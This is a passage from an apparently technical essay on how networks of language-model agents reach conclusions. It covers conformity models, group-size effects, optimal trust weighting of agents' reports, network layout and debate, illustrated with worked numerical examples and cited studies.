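Berjawi and colleagues' conclusion that discussion in language makes a minority more powerful than classical models predict depends on which classical model they use for comparison. Their version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model assumes that neutral agents give half their weight to their starting opinion in every round, but the prompt didn't ask for this and showed each agent only its previous opinion. On AI regulation, the one topic on which the agents hardly moved by themselves, whenever there were fixed agents the others held on to their starting opinions less than the Friedkin-Johnsen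 model predicts, but the minority moved them less than plain averaging would have.

On the other three topics, the neutral agents drifted towards agreement by 0.66 to 0.78 even without fixed agents. Yazici and colleagues found the same kind of lean. The fixed agents always pushed in the direction of the drift, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Berjawi and colleagues suggest repeating it with the fixed agents at −2.

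The practical danger is still considerable, because four stubborn agents out of 50 moved the others by 0.68 on the topic without a drift, about a third of the way from neutral to the extreme.

### Conformity that strengthens with agreement

When 60% of an averaging agent's peers favour an option, the agent's belief in that option moves towards 60%. An agent that conforms more strongly might adopt the majority's option 80% of the time. The next round then starts with a larger majority, which makes agents even more likely to adopt its option.

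Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the group's average choice between two options, from −1 if everyone chooses the second to +1 if everyone chooses the first. Then, in a large group:

m in the next round = tanh[(c × m + b) / T]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. Here b is each agent's own lean towards the first option, T is the randomness of its choices, and c is its conformity multiplied by the number of peers it hears. When c/T is below 1, a small majority shrinks in the next round unless the lean sustains it, but when c/T is above 1, it grows even without a lean.

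With a lean of b = 0.1 and T = 1, an agent alone chooses the first option 55% of the time. In a group with c = 0.5, the share choosing it settles at 60%. The share settles at 81% at the threshold, c = 1, and at 95% when c = 1.5. When c = 1.5, the group can also settle on the option its members slightly disfavour, if more than about 60% of them happen to choose it at the start.

Okawa tested 11 models on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two letters or deciding whether "Jane" or "John" should get a set of tasks. In two more realistic tasks, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios, and six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged answers written by those two models. Okawa varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0.1, the investors settled on American shares and the judges settled on their own model's answers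 within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted these biases better. The bias in these two tasks changed sharply with temperature, and a difference of about 0.1 could decide whether a group became biased. In the choices with no right answer, the change was more gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups.

However, temperature in the equation also affects how an agent chooses on its own. With b = 0.1 and T = 0.1, a lone agent already chooses its favourite 88% of the time. A unanimous group at low temperature is therefore weak evidence of conformity. Growth in bias after the first round is better evidence, since only the later rounds include peers' answers.

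Okawa also estimated conformity from how the groups moved between rounds. On the task with names, Llama models tended to follow their peers, and DeepSeek followed them most strongly. The GPT models moved slightly away from the majority, so their estimates were negative. A group with negative conformity has no threshold to cross. A designer would have to measure c for the model in use, and can then lower it by letting each agent see fewer peers. Raising the temperature also lowers c/T, but a task that needs exact steps, such as a calculation, may not tolerate the extra randomness.

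### Why the size of the group changes the result

In Okawa's equation, a larger group creates more pressure because each agent hears more peers at once. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that size matters even when agents meet only in pairs. At each meeting, two agents chosen at random each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The group nearly always agrees on one word, even though there is no reward for agreeing as a group.

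Querying a model at every step would cost too much for large groups, so the researchers recorded the probability that each of four models would choose each word after every possible history, then ran the game from those records. A GPT-4o agent with no history had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of these agents agreed on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand.

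Luck in the first few meetings largely decides the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where any slight tendency in how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome instead. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranged from two agents, for Llama 3.1 with one pair of words, to about ten thousand, for QwQ-32B with another pair.

Groups could also overturn the preference of their members. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". Averaging can't produce this, because averaging identical preferences gives the same preference. The standard mathematical version of the game can't either, because its agents have fixed preferences. A language model's preference depends on its recent inputs, so its first choice may be a poor predictor of how it will respond to a mixed history. When tested alone,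 the four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

Flint and colleagues rewarded agents for choosing the same word as each other, and there was no correct word. Agents that are looking for a true answer and have evidence about it may behave differently. The game is more like agreeing on a shared label, format or plan. For such choices, a trial with three copies of GPT-4o would have shown a 60–40 split, which looks like mild randomness, while a deployment with a thousand copies would have made the same choice every time.

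## Setting trust weights, and when weighting helps or harms

In DeGroot's model, an agent's position in the network can give it more influence than its accuracy justifies. An orchestrator that collects the agents' reports directly can avoid this by choosing each agent's trust weight, meaning how much the agent's report moves the orchestrator's belief. Probability theory gives the best weights if the orchestrator knows how accurate each agent is. Usually it has to estimate their accuracy, and with bad estimates it can do worse than a simple vote.

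### The best weights for yes-or-no reports

Suppose an agent is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, its "yes" should add log[p/(1 − p)] to the orchestrator's log-odds, and its "no" should subtract the same amount. If the claim starts at even odds and the agents err independently, the orchestrator adds up these amounts, positive and negative, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.

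The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich show in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) that no other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every combination of votes.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

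An agent with 90% accuracy counts for more than five agents with 60% accuracy combined. An agent that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, because the opposite of its answer is right 60% of the time. If all the agents are equally accurate and better than chance, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight log[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)] for an agent that answers questions with K options correctly with probability p. With four options, an agent that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight of 0.69, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time. The formula assumes that an agent's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options and are independent of other agents' mistakes. Agents that tend to choose the same tempting wrong option violate this assumption.

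### One strong agent and four weak ones

Suppose an orchestrator credits one agent with 90% accuracy and four others with 60% each. The strong agent has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have 1.62 between them, so they can't outvote it. The weighted vote always gives the strong agent's answer and is right 90% of the time.

A simple majority does worse. When the strong agent is right, the majority is right if at least two of the other four are, which happens 82.1% of the time. When the strong agent is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. So the majority's accuracy is 0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 47.5%, or 78.6%.

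Now suppose the strong agent is actually right only 55% of the time, perhaps because the orchestrator measured its accuracy on easier questions. The weighted vote still follows it and is right 55% of the time, while a majority vote is right 66.5% of the time. The two rules do equally well when the agent's true accuracy is about 72.6%.

The weighted vote does so badly here because it gives one agent complete control, which happens with these four peers whenever that agent's credited accuracy is above 83.5%. If the orchestrator caps the credited accuracy at 80%, the other four can overrule the agent when they all agree. The weighted vote is then right 89.0% of the time if the agent really has 90% accuracy, and 59.4% of the time if it has 55%. The cap therefore lowers the vote's accuracy by one percentage point when the original estimate was right and raises it by more than four when the estimate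 was badly wrong.

Weighting is likely to help if the agents' accuracies differ, the orchestrator has measured them against correct answers, the measurements still hold for the new task, and the agents don't make the same errors.

### The best weights for numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the matching rule is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, each agent's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance. The rule comes from a 1969 forecasting paper by Bates and Granger, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues describe in their review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

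Suppose two agents estimate the cost of a repair without bias, and their typical errors are 100 and 200 dollars. Their variances are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the better agent gets 80% of the weight and the other 20%. The combined estimate has a typical error of 89 dollars. With equal weights the error is 112 dollars, which is worse than using the better agent alone.

When errors are correlated, the rule becomes:

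weight on the better agent = (V₂ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

Here V₁ and V₂ are the error variances of the better and the weaker agent, and C is the correlation multiplied by the two typical errors. For the same two agents:

| Correlation of errors | Weight on better agent | Weight on weaker agent | Typical combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 89 dollars |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 dollars |
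| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 89 dollars |

At a correlation of 0.8, the weaker agent gets a negative weight, even though its estimates are unbiased and informative, because its errors are mostly larger versions of the better agent's. If the weaker agent says 1,100 dollars and the better one says 1,000, something has probably pushed both estimates up, and the weaker one further, so the best combined estimate is 967 dollars, below both. An agent makes the same kind of correction when it subtracts a first report already contained in two later ones.

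Negative weights are risky, however. If the orchestrator uses the weights for a correlation of 0.8 but the errors are independent, the typical error is 149 dollars, compared with 100 dollars if it had ignored the weaker agent.

Equally accurate agents can also deserve different weights. Suppose two of three such agents run on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while the third agent's errors are independent of theirs. The best weights are about 26% for each of the two similar agents and 47% for the third.

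### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have tried these formulas for decades, and a plain average often does better. Wang and colleagues report broad agreement that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. Economists call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the best weights can't do worse than equal ones.

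*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises Smith and Wallis's explanation of why weighting forecasts can do more harm than good. The theory applies to the true best weights, but forecasters have to estimate these from past errors. When the best weights are close to equal, the uncertainty added by estimating them can outweigh the benefit of using unequal weights.

Suppose two agents make independent errors, typically 100 dollars for one and 120 for the other. Weighting their answers equally gives a typical error of 78.1 dollars, and the best weights, 59% and 41%, reduce it only to 76.8. If the orchestrator estimates the weights from ten test questions, the typical error is about 80 dollars, which is worse than with equal weights. It needs nearly 30 questions to match equal weights, assuming normally distributed errors.

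Estimating correlations makes this harder. For ten agents, the full formula requires 10 variances and 45 correlations. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights can be further from the best ones than equal weights are, and weights that were right in the past can fail when conditions change. The same can happen in an agent network when a new model version or prompt makes an agent's record out of date.

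The puzzle is strongest when forecasts are similar in quality, and the agents in a network may differ in quality far more than economic forecasts do.

### Testing agents on questions with known answers

A short test also gives unreliable weights for votes. Suppose an orchestrator tests the agent with 90% accuracy and the four with 60% on five questions each. The strong agent gets the highest score outright only 49% of the time. With twenty questions each, this rises to nearly 95%.

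A perfect score causes a problem because log[p/(1 − p)] is infinite when p is 1. An agent that is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of answering all five questions correctly, and the formula would then let it overrule everyone. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when the true accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for every set of them. For small samples they analyse a cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus one half, which works with as little as one test question per agent but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding agent. Another option is a Bayesian weight. If the orchestrator initially considers every accuracy equally likely, this weight is log[(number right + 1)/(number wrong + 1)], or 1.79 for five right out of five.

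The effects of early luck can become permanent if trust also decides which agents the orchestrator asks. Suppose it tries an agent with 90% accuracy and one with 60% once each, then always asks the one with the better record. There is a 6% chance that the better agent answers wrong and the weaker one answers right. The weaker agent's measured accuracy will then always be above zero while the better agent's stays at zero, so the orchestrator never asks the better agent again. To avoid this, it has to keep testing agents it doesn't trust.

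In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted a method Roger Cooke developed for panels of human experts. Each model assigned probabilities to the options in multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to test the panel. A model's weight was proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it had given to the correct answers, so one confident mistake could lower its weight a lot. A model that gives the correct answer 90% every time scores 0.90. If it instead gives the correct answer 1% on one question in ten and 90% on the rest, its score falls to 0.57.

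The panel's answer was the option with the highest weighted average probability. The table shows accuracy in percent on the exam benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

| Panel | Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal averaging | Cooke weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | MMLU | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three leading models | MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
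| Seven mixed models | MMLU | 93.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven mixed models | MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

With three strong models, weighting made little difference on MMLU. With seven models of mixed quality, it beat a majority vote by 2.0 points on MMLU and 3.6 on MMLU-Pro. But on MMLU-Pro the weighted panel was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Weighting mostly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy, and an orchestrator could have done the same by leaving them out.

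Weights can also differ by subject, but subject-specific weights need more test questions. With fifty test questions per subject, they gave the seven-model panel 87.4% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.8% when each model had one weight for all subjects. With only five questions per subject, single weights did better, with 86.5% accuracy compared with 85.9%. Subject-specific weights matter more when an agent is weak in a particular subject. In one test, Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial agents designed to be generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, a majority vote was right 71.6% of the time, single weights 84.7% and subject-specific Cooke weights 88.9%.

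In all these tests, the questions used to set the weights came from the same exams as the other questions. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not carry over to a task that the test questions don't represent.

### Stated confidence is a poor substitute

An orchestrator without test questions might ask each agent how confident it is and use the answer as a weight. This works only if a given level of confidence means the same thing for every agent, and Zheng and Zhang's figures show that it doesn't. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 got 26% of questions wrong and gave over four-fifths of those wrong answers a probability above 70%. Gemini 3 Flash did so for over three-quarters of its wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about a quarter.

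Weighting these models by stated confidence would give GPT-5.4's mistakes more weight than Claude's, even though GPT-5.4 was the least accurate of the three. The orchestrator would create a similar problem if it treated a persuasive explanation as a sign of reliability.

Stated confidence is still useful once the orchestrator has checked it against results. If an agent is right on 70% of the questions where it claims 90% confidence, its reports on those questions should have a weight of 0.85 instead of 2.20. Its reports can then have a lower weight on questions where it states less confidence, which a single accuracy score doesn't allow.

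### Trust earned by agreeing with the group

Correct answers can be expensive to obtain, so an orchestrator may judge agents by how often they agree with others. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives a formula for what a fallible judge observes when its errors are independent of the agent's:

apparent accuracy = (judge's accuracy × agent's accuracy) + (1 − judge's accuracy) × (1 − agent's accuracy)

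A judge that is right 60% of the time rates an agent with 90% accuracy as right 58% of the time, and an agent with 60% accuracy as right 52% of the time. It underrates both but still ranks them correctly.

Ai and colleagues go further and use how often agents agree to work out each agent's true accuracy. Suppose agent A is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and agents B and C are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, A agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and B and C agree with each other on 52%. If all three do better than guessing, only one set of accuracies fits these agreement rates, so the orchestrator can work out the accuracies without knowing the correct answers.

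The method can fail badly when agents share errors. Suppose that B and C run on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. They still agree with A on 58% of questions, but now agree with each other on 81%. Because the same calculation counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, it gives estimates of 89% for B and C and 60% for A, almost exactly the reverse of the truth. A vote weighted by these estimates is right 68% of the time, while A alone is right 90% of the time.

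This danger did not stop the method from helping in Ai and colleagues' experiments, although their gains were modest. They combined four models from different developers, including GPT-4o, on MMLU, on a set of choices between two chatbot replies, and on predictions of which women would drop out of a maternal health programme in India. In percent:

| Task | Majority vote | Weights from agreement | Best single model |
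|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between replies | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Health programme | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Across all three tasks and 16 combinations of models, the weights beat a majority vote in 47 of 48 cases. Part of the gain probably comes from ties, which are common with four voters and which a majority vote can't settle. An orchestrator without an answer key wouldn't know which single model was best, so it couldn't reliably match the last column.

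Using all eight available models, including weaker ones from the same developers, lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on all three tasks, for example from 73.7% to 72.4% for the replies. An orchestrator with the best possible weights could have ignored the extra reports, so the estimated weights must have been wrong enough to reduce accuracy. A likely reason is that models from the same family share errors.

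Ai and colleagues also prove that correlated errors do not affect the choice of answer when they arise only from differences in question difficulty. Hard questions make all the agents less accurate at once, which correlates their errors across a set of questions. In the paper's model, difficulty reduces every agent's weight by the same factor, so the answer with the largest total weight stays the same, although the orchestrator should be less confident in it. The proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent on each individual question, so it does not cover agents that read the same misleading document.

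### Whether language models use a track record

A language model acting as orchestrator can read its peers' past answers and decide whom to trust. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They first trained two small models to answer mathematics and programming questions with help from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Each model saw both peers' answers to five earlier questions, then their answers to the new one. The training rewarded only a correct final answer.

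The researchers then switched the peers, so that the one with the perfect record answered wrongly and the other correctly. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 points. The models had learned to judge the new answers and mostly ignored who gave them. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

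Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the past answers and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it gets that conclusion along with the new question and the peers' new answers. Since the model judges the peers before it sees the new question or answers, it can't base its judgement on whichever new answer sounds best.

Larger models were good at the first step. When one of four peers was always right and the other three gave deliberately wrong answers, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer between 85% and 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The record of past answers had no answer key, so the models had to work out which answers were correct.

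They also used what they had learned, to different degrees. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions when the peers gave answers without reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the good record is wrong.

| Model | Alone | Peers, no record | Two steps, record holds | Two steps, record reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 84.4 | 97.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 77.8 |
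| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 78.9 |

The record added 13 points to Gemini's score when it held and took away 18 when it was reversed. At those rates, the record has to hold on at least 57% of questions for Gemini to benefit. GPT-5-mini gained and lost less, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully. The test had only 90 questions, so each one is worth more than a point.

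This was also an easy test of trust. The reliable peer was always right because the researchers had given it the correct answers, so five past questions were enough to identify it. Agents with accuracies of 90% and 60% would be much harder to tell apart after five questions.

When the peers were real models trying to answer correctly, the benefit was small and uneven. With such peers on MMLU-Pro, the two-step method raised the number of correct answers out of 90 by three for DeepSeek V3.2 and by one for GPT-5.2, but lowered it by two for Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models gained little because its knowledge largely overlapped with theirs.

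### Choosing between equal weights, measured weights and none

An orchestrator, or the person designing it, can choose weights as follows:

1. Group together reports that share an evidence root, so that copies don't count as extra votes. If there are no test questions with known answers that resemble the real task, give the remaining reports equal weights. Don't replace the missing measurements with stated confidence or agreement with the group.
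2. If there are test questions, have each agent answer them alone, since an agent that has read its peers' answers is partly being tested on their accuracy. Give no weight to an agent that does no better than guessing. Avoid negative weights unless there is enough data to estimate the correlations well.
3. Keep equal weights if the differences between the remaining agents could be luck. With 50 test questions, two agents that are both right 75% of the time can easily differ by 9 points.
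4. If the differences are larger, use log[(number right + 1)/(number wrong + 1)] for yes-or-no questions, and cap the weights so that no agent can overrule all the others by itself. Use separate weights for each subject only if there are dozens of test questions in each.
5. Compare the weighted vote with equal weights and with the best agent alone, on questions that played no part in setting the weights. If the best agent alone does at least as well, use it and give the others no weight.
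6. Repeat the test when a model, a prompt or the type of task changes, and include the agents that currently have little or no weight.

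## Choosing who hears whom, and when

The layout of a network determines which reports each agent receives and when, and trust weights then determine how much those reports count. A designer has to decide whether agents answer before seeing each other's work, whether they report to a central agent or to one another, how many peers each agent hears from, and how many rounds of exchange they get.

### Answering alone first

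In the running example, a vote of five private answers is right 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for an endless queue of agents that announce their answers in turn. Private first answers also give the orchestrator a record of whether the panel agreed from the start or a single agent persuaded the other four. The orchestrator can also calculate how often discussion replaced right answers with wrong ones. But it has to keep the first answers and use them, because committing to an answer did not by itself protect the receivers in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

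Agents that answer alone do badly when each holds a different part of the evidence, as in Anthropic's hidden-profile task. A designer can check for this by giving one agent all the evidence. If that agent clearly beats the group's vote, the agents need to exchange facts.

If agents skip the private answer, the usual sign of trouble is a result that depends on who speaks first. To check for this, the designer can rerun the same questions in a different speaking order. If the final answer keeps matching the first speaker's, the later agents are adding little except apparent support.

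### Revising after seeing other estimates

Two well-known experiments with people seem to disagree about whether a group should revise its first answers after comparing them. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates several times. Some saw the average of the others' estimates or the full list, while a control group saw neither. Those who saw the others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective error did not shrink. The range of estimates also narrowed and left the truth near its edge, so it became a worse guide for an outside observer.

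In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Everyone in the decentralised network was equally well connected, while one person in the centralised network had far more influence than the rest. Exchanging answers made the group's estimate more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

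A hub can't explain why the two experiments differ, because Lorenz and colleagues' groups had none. A small calculation shows what can. Suppose the true value is 100 and three agents estimate 100, 120 and 140, so their average is 120. Some or all of them then move halfway towards that average:

| Who moves | New estimates | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 110, 120, 130 | 120 |
| Everyone except the most accurate agent | 100, 120, 130 | 116.7 |
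| Everyone except the least accurate agent | 110, 120, 140 | 123.3 |

When everyone moves by the same proportion, the spread halves and the average stays where it was. The true value, which was at the edge of the range, is now outside it. This is close to what Lorenz and colleagues found. For the average to improve, the more accurate agents have to revise their estimates less than the others do. Becker and colleagues attribute their result to this pattern, in which people with better estimates revised them less.

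The starting estimates matter too. If the three agents had begun at 80, 100 and 120, their average would already have been exact, and exchanging estimates could only have left it unchanged or made it worse. In the mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), whether influence helps similarly depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 4,002 people and also concluded that network structure alone does not determine whether influence helps.

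Designers of a network of language models should therefore measure, rather than assume, that agents that are right yield less often than agents that are wrong. Help and harm nearly cancelled out in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

Evaluations should also score the group's answer, not just its members' answers. When all three agents in the example move halfway to the average, their mean squared error falls from 667 to 467, but the average itself stays the same, so an orchestrator that averages their answers gains nothing.

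### Reporting to a central agent or to each other

A central agent can divide the work, notice when two reports conflict and send an agent back for more. Its weakness is that every conclusion passes through it. When agents communicate directly, a fact can go straight to the agent that needs it, but they send many more messages and have more chances to hear the same evidence twice.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these layouts on six benchmarks of multi-step tasks. (This is a different group from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who studied correlated errors.) The study covered 260 combinations of model, agent arrangement and benchmark. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arrangements were a single agent, three agents working separately, three reporting to an orchestrator, three debating with each other, and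 a hybrid with an orchestrator and some exchange between peers.

The table gives results for five of the benchmarks. The last three columns show the change relative to a single agent, so +80.8% means the share of tasks solved rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent | No exchange | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
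| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, separate agents solved 1.7% more than a single agent, and agents with an orchestrator solved 19.2% fewer.

The records of the runs suggest that the results vary so much because some tasks divide among agents better than others. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, all at the same time. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. When three agents split that task, one researched a recipe that a single search would have returned, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

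Kim and colleagues also propose that groups stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The evidence for this threshold is thin, because the effect is no longer statistically significant when they account for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). A single agent solved only 34% of the command-line tasks, yet adding an orchestrator still made results worse. A better first test seems to be whether the work divides into independent parts.

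### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The paper measures "trace-level error amplification" relative to a single agent, which is set at 1. The figure is 4.4 with an orchestrator, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for debate and 17.2 for agents that work separately. The agents that work separately never read each other's work, so the 17.2 can't measure misplaced trust between peers.

Kim and colleagues define the measure as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, not as a count of wrong answers. They estimate it from the text of each run's records and describe the estimate in words, without a formula. The definition also fits the separate agents poorly. Those agents don't coordinate, so Kim and colleagues' own classification of errors includes no coordination failures for them, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

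The differences are much smaller when measured by mistakes. Separate agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the arrangements with an orchestrator, debate or both made 22.7% fewer on average. In the same paper, the share of tasks that a group failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that a single agent failed.

The poor results from separate agents in this experiment also aren't evidence against voting. The program that collected their outputs joined them together without comparing them or looking for a majority, so one agent's wrong answer went straight into the result. This kind of arrangement fails visibly, leaving unresolved contradictions in the final output.

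Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict how well each arrangement would do. On configurations not used in the fit, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added very little. Error amplification had no detectable effect of its own.

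The full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. Its record was worse when the researchers tried three newer models on the web-browsing tasks. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, and the hybrid was best for none of them. The scores were as follows, in percent:

| Arrangement | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
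|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| No exchange | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| Orchestrator | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Debate | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 39 | 44 | 40 |

Each score probably comes from about 100 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The orchestrator and the debate both beat a single agent with every model, but neither was consistently better than the other.

A designer choosing between an orchestrator and direct exchange can look for a different failure in each. An orchestrator can give a wrong final answer even though most of the reports it received were right. In direct exchange, every agent can end with a wrong answer even though at least one began with the right one.

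### How many peers each agent hears

Hearing more peers gives an agent more evidence, but it can also lead a whole group to abandon a good idea at the same time. Kevin Zollman showed this with a simulation in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose between two methods, using whichever currently looks better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they can see. In some conditions, groups whose members saw fewer colleagues' results were more likely to settle on the better method, but they took longer to do so.

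In a simplified version, six agents try a new tool that succeeds 60% of the time, while the old one succeeds 50% of the time. Each agent tests the new tool five times and abandons it if fewer than half of the results it has seen are successes. If every agent sees all thirty results, there is a 9.7% chance that all six abandon the better tool, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each agent sees only its own five results, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But an average of 32% of the agents abandon the new tool after the first round, and they keep using the worse one until they hear from the agents that kept testing.

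This argument applies only when agents' beliefs determine what evidence they collect next. If the agents already have all the evidence they will ever get, and weigh it correctly, they gain nothing from hearing less of it.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) reports that, even where the argument applies, the benefit does not hold up when the simulation's settings change. The blogger jweisber ran similar simulations with ten agents and saw the benefit only when the better method's advantage was below about 2.5 percentage points. The benefit also faded as each agent collected more data. In the example with the tools, if each agent ran 100 tests instead of five, the chance that fewer than half of the pooled 600 results were successes would be less than one in a million. Sparse communication therefore suits hard problems with little data and mostly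 causes delay elsewhere.

Delay can also do harm if someone acts on the agents' views before they settle. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds to the same kind of model a propagandist who passes misleading results to policy makers while the scientists are still making up their minds. In some cases the slower network is better for the scientists but worse for the policy makers, because the propagandist has more time to mislead the policy makers.

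Limiting the number of peers also makes sense because more peers add pressure to conform in Okawa's model, and preferences were usually slightly stronger in Li and colleagues' fully connected layout. In Kim and colleagues' fit, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the total number of turns, so each agent can do less reasoning under a fixed budget. When they tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from expanding an orchestrated group beyond five.

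If agents hear too many peers, the group tends to drop an option in the first round and never test it again. One remedy is to have an agent keep testing the dropped option for a while. If agents hear too few peers, those far apart in the network still disagree at the deadline, or repeat work that others have finished. Giving every agent the same number of peers avoids creating a hub.

### Debate between language models

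In a debate, agents answer a question, read each other's arguments and answer again, often several times. Three agents that each write three answers produce nine, so a fair test compares them with one agent that also answers nine times and takes a vote. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reviews several studies that compared debate with this kind of baseline or with a single well-prompted model, and debate did not reliably win. In one equal-budget comparison it cites, debate or combining answers did better at some budgets, and repeated answering did better at others. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that copies of one model do better when each corrects its own work in isolation than when they debate without guidance.

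Kim and colleagues' results for debate look better, especially in financial analysis, but their comparison may have been unequal. They say in one place that every arrangement had the same number of reasoning tokens (units of text), but in another that the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget.

Debate has a clearer advantage when the participants know different things. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Without such a difference, the results were mixed.

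Debate can also affect bias. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents questions about social groups that did not contain enough information to answer, so the correct answer was always "unknown" and any other answer relied on a stereotype. The agents had instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4.1-mini's final answers on one benchmark that were free of stereotypes.

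| Role of the agents | Single agent | Cooperating pair | Debating pair | Competing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represent the groups in the question | 75.8 | 70.6 | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 91.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 85.8 |

Cooperation and debate were much better than competition, but cooperating or debating pairs still gave more stereotyped answers than a single agent in 46 of 54 comparisons across three models and three benchmarks.

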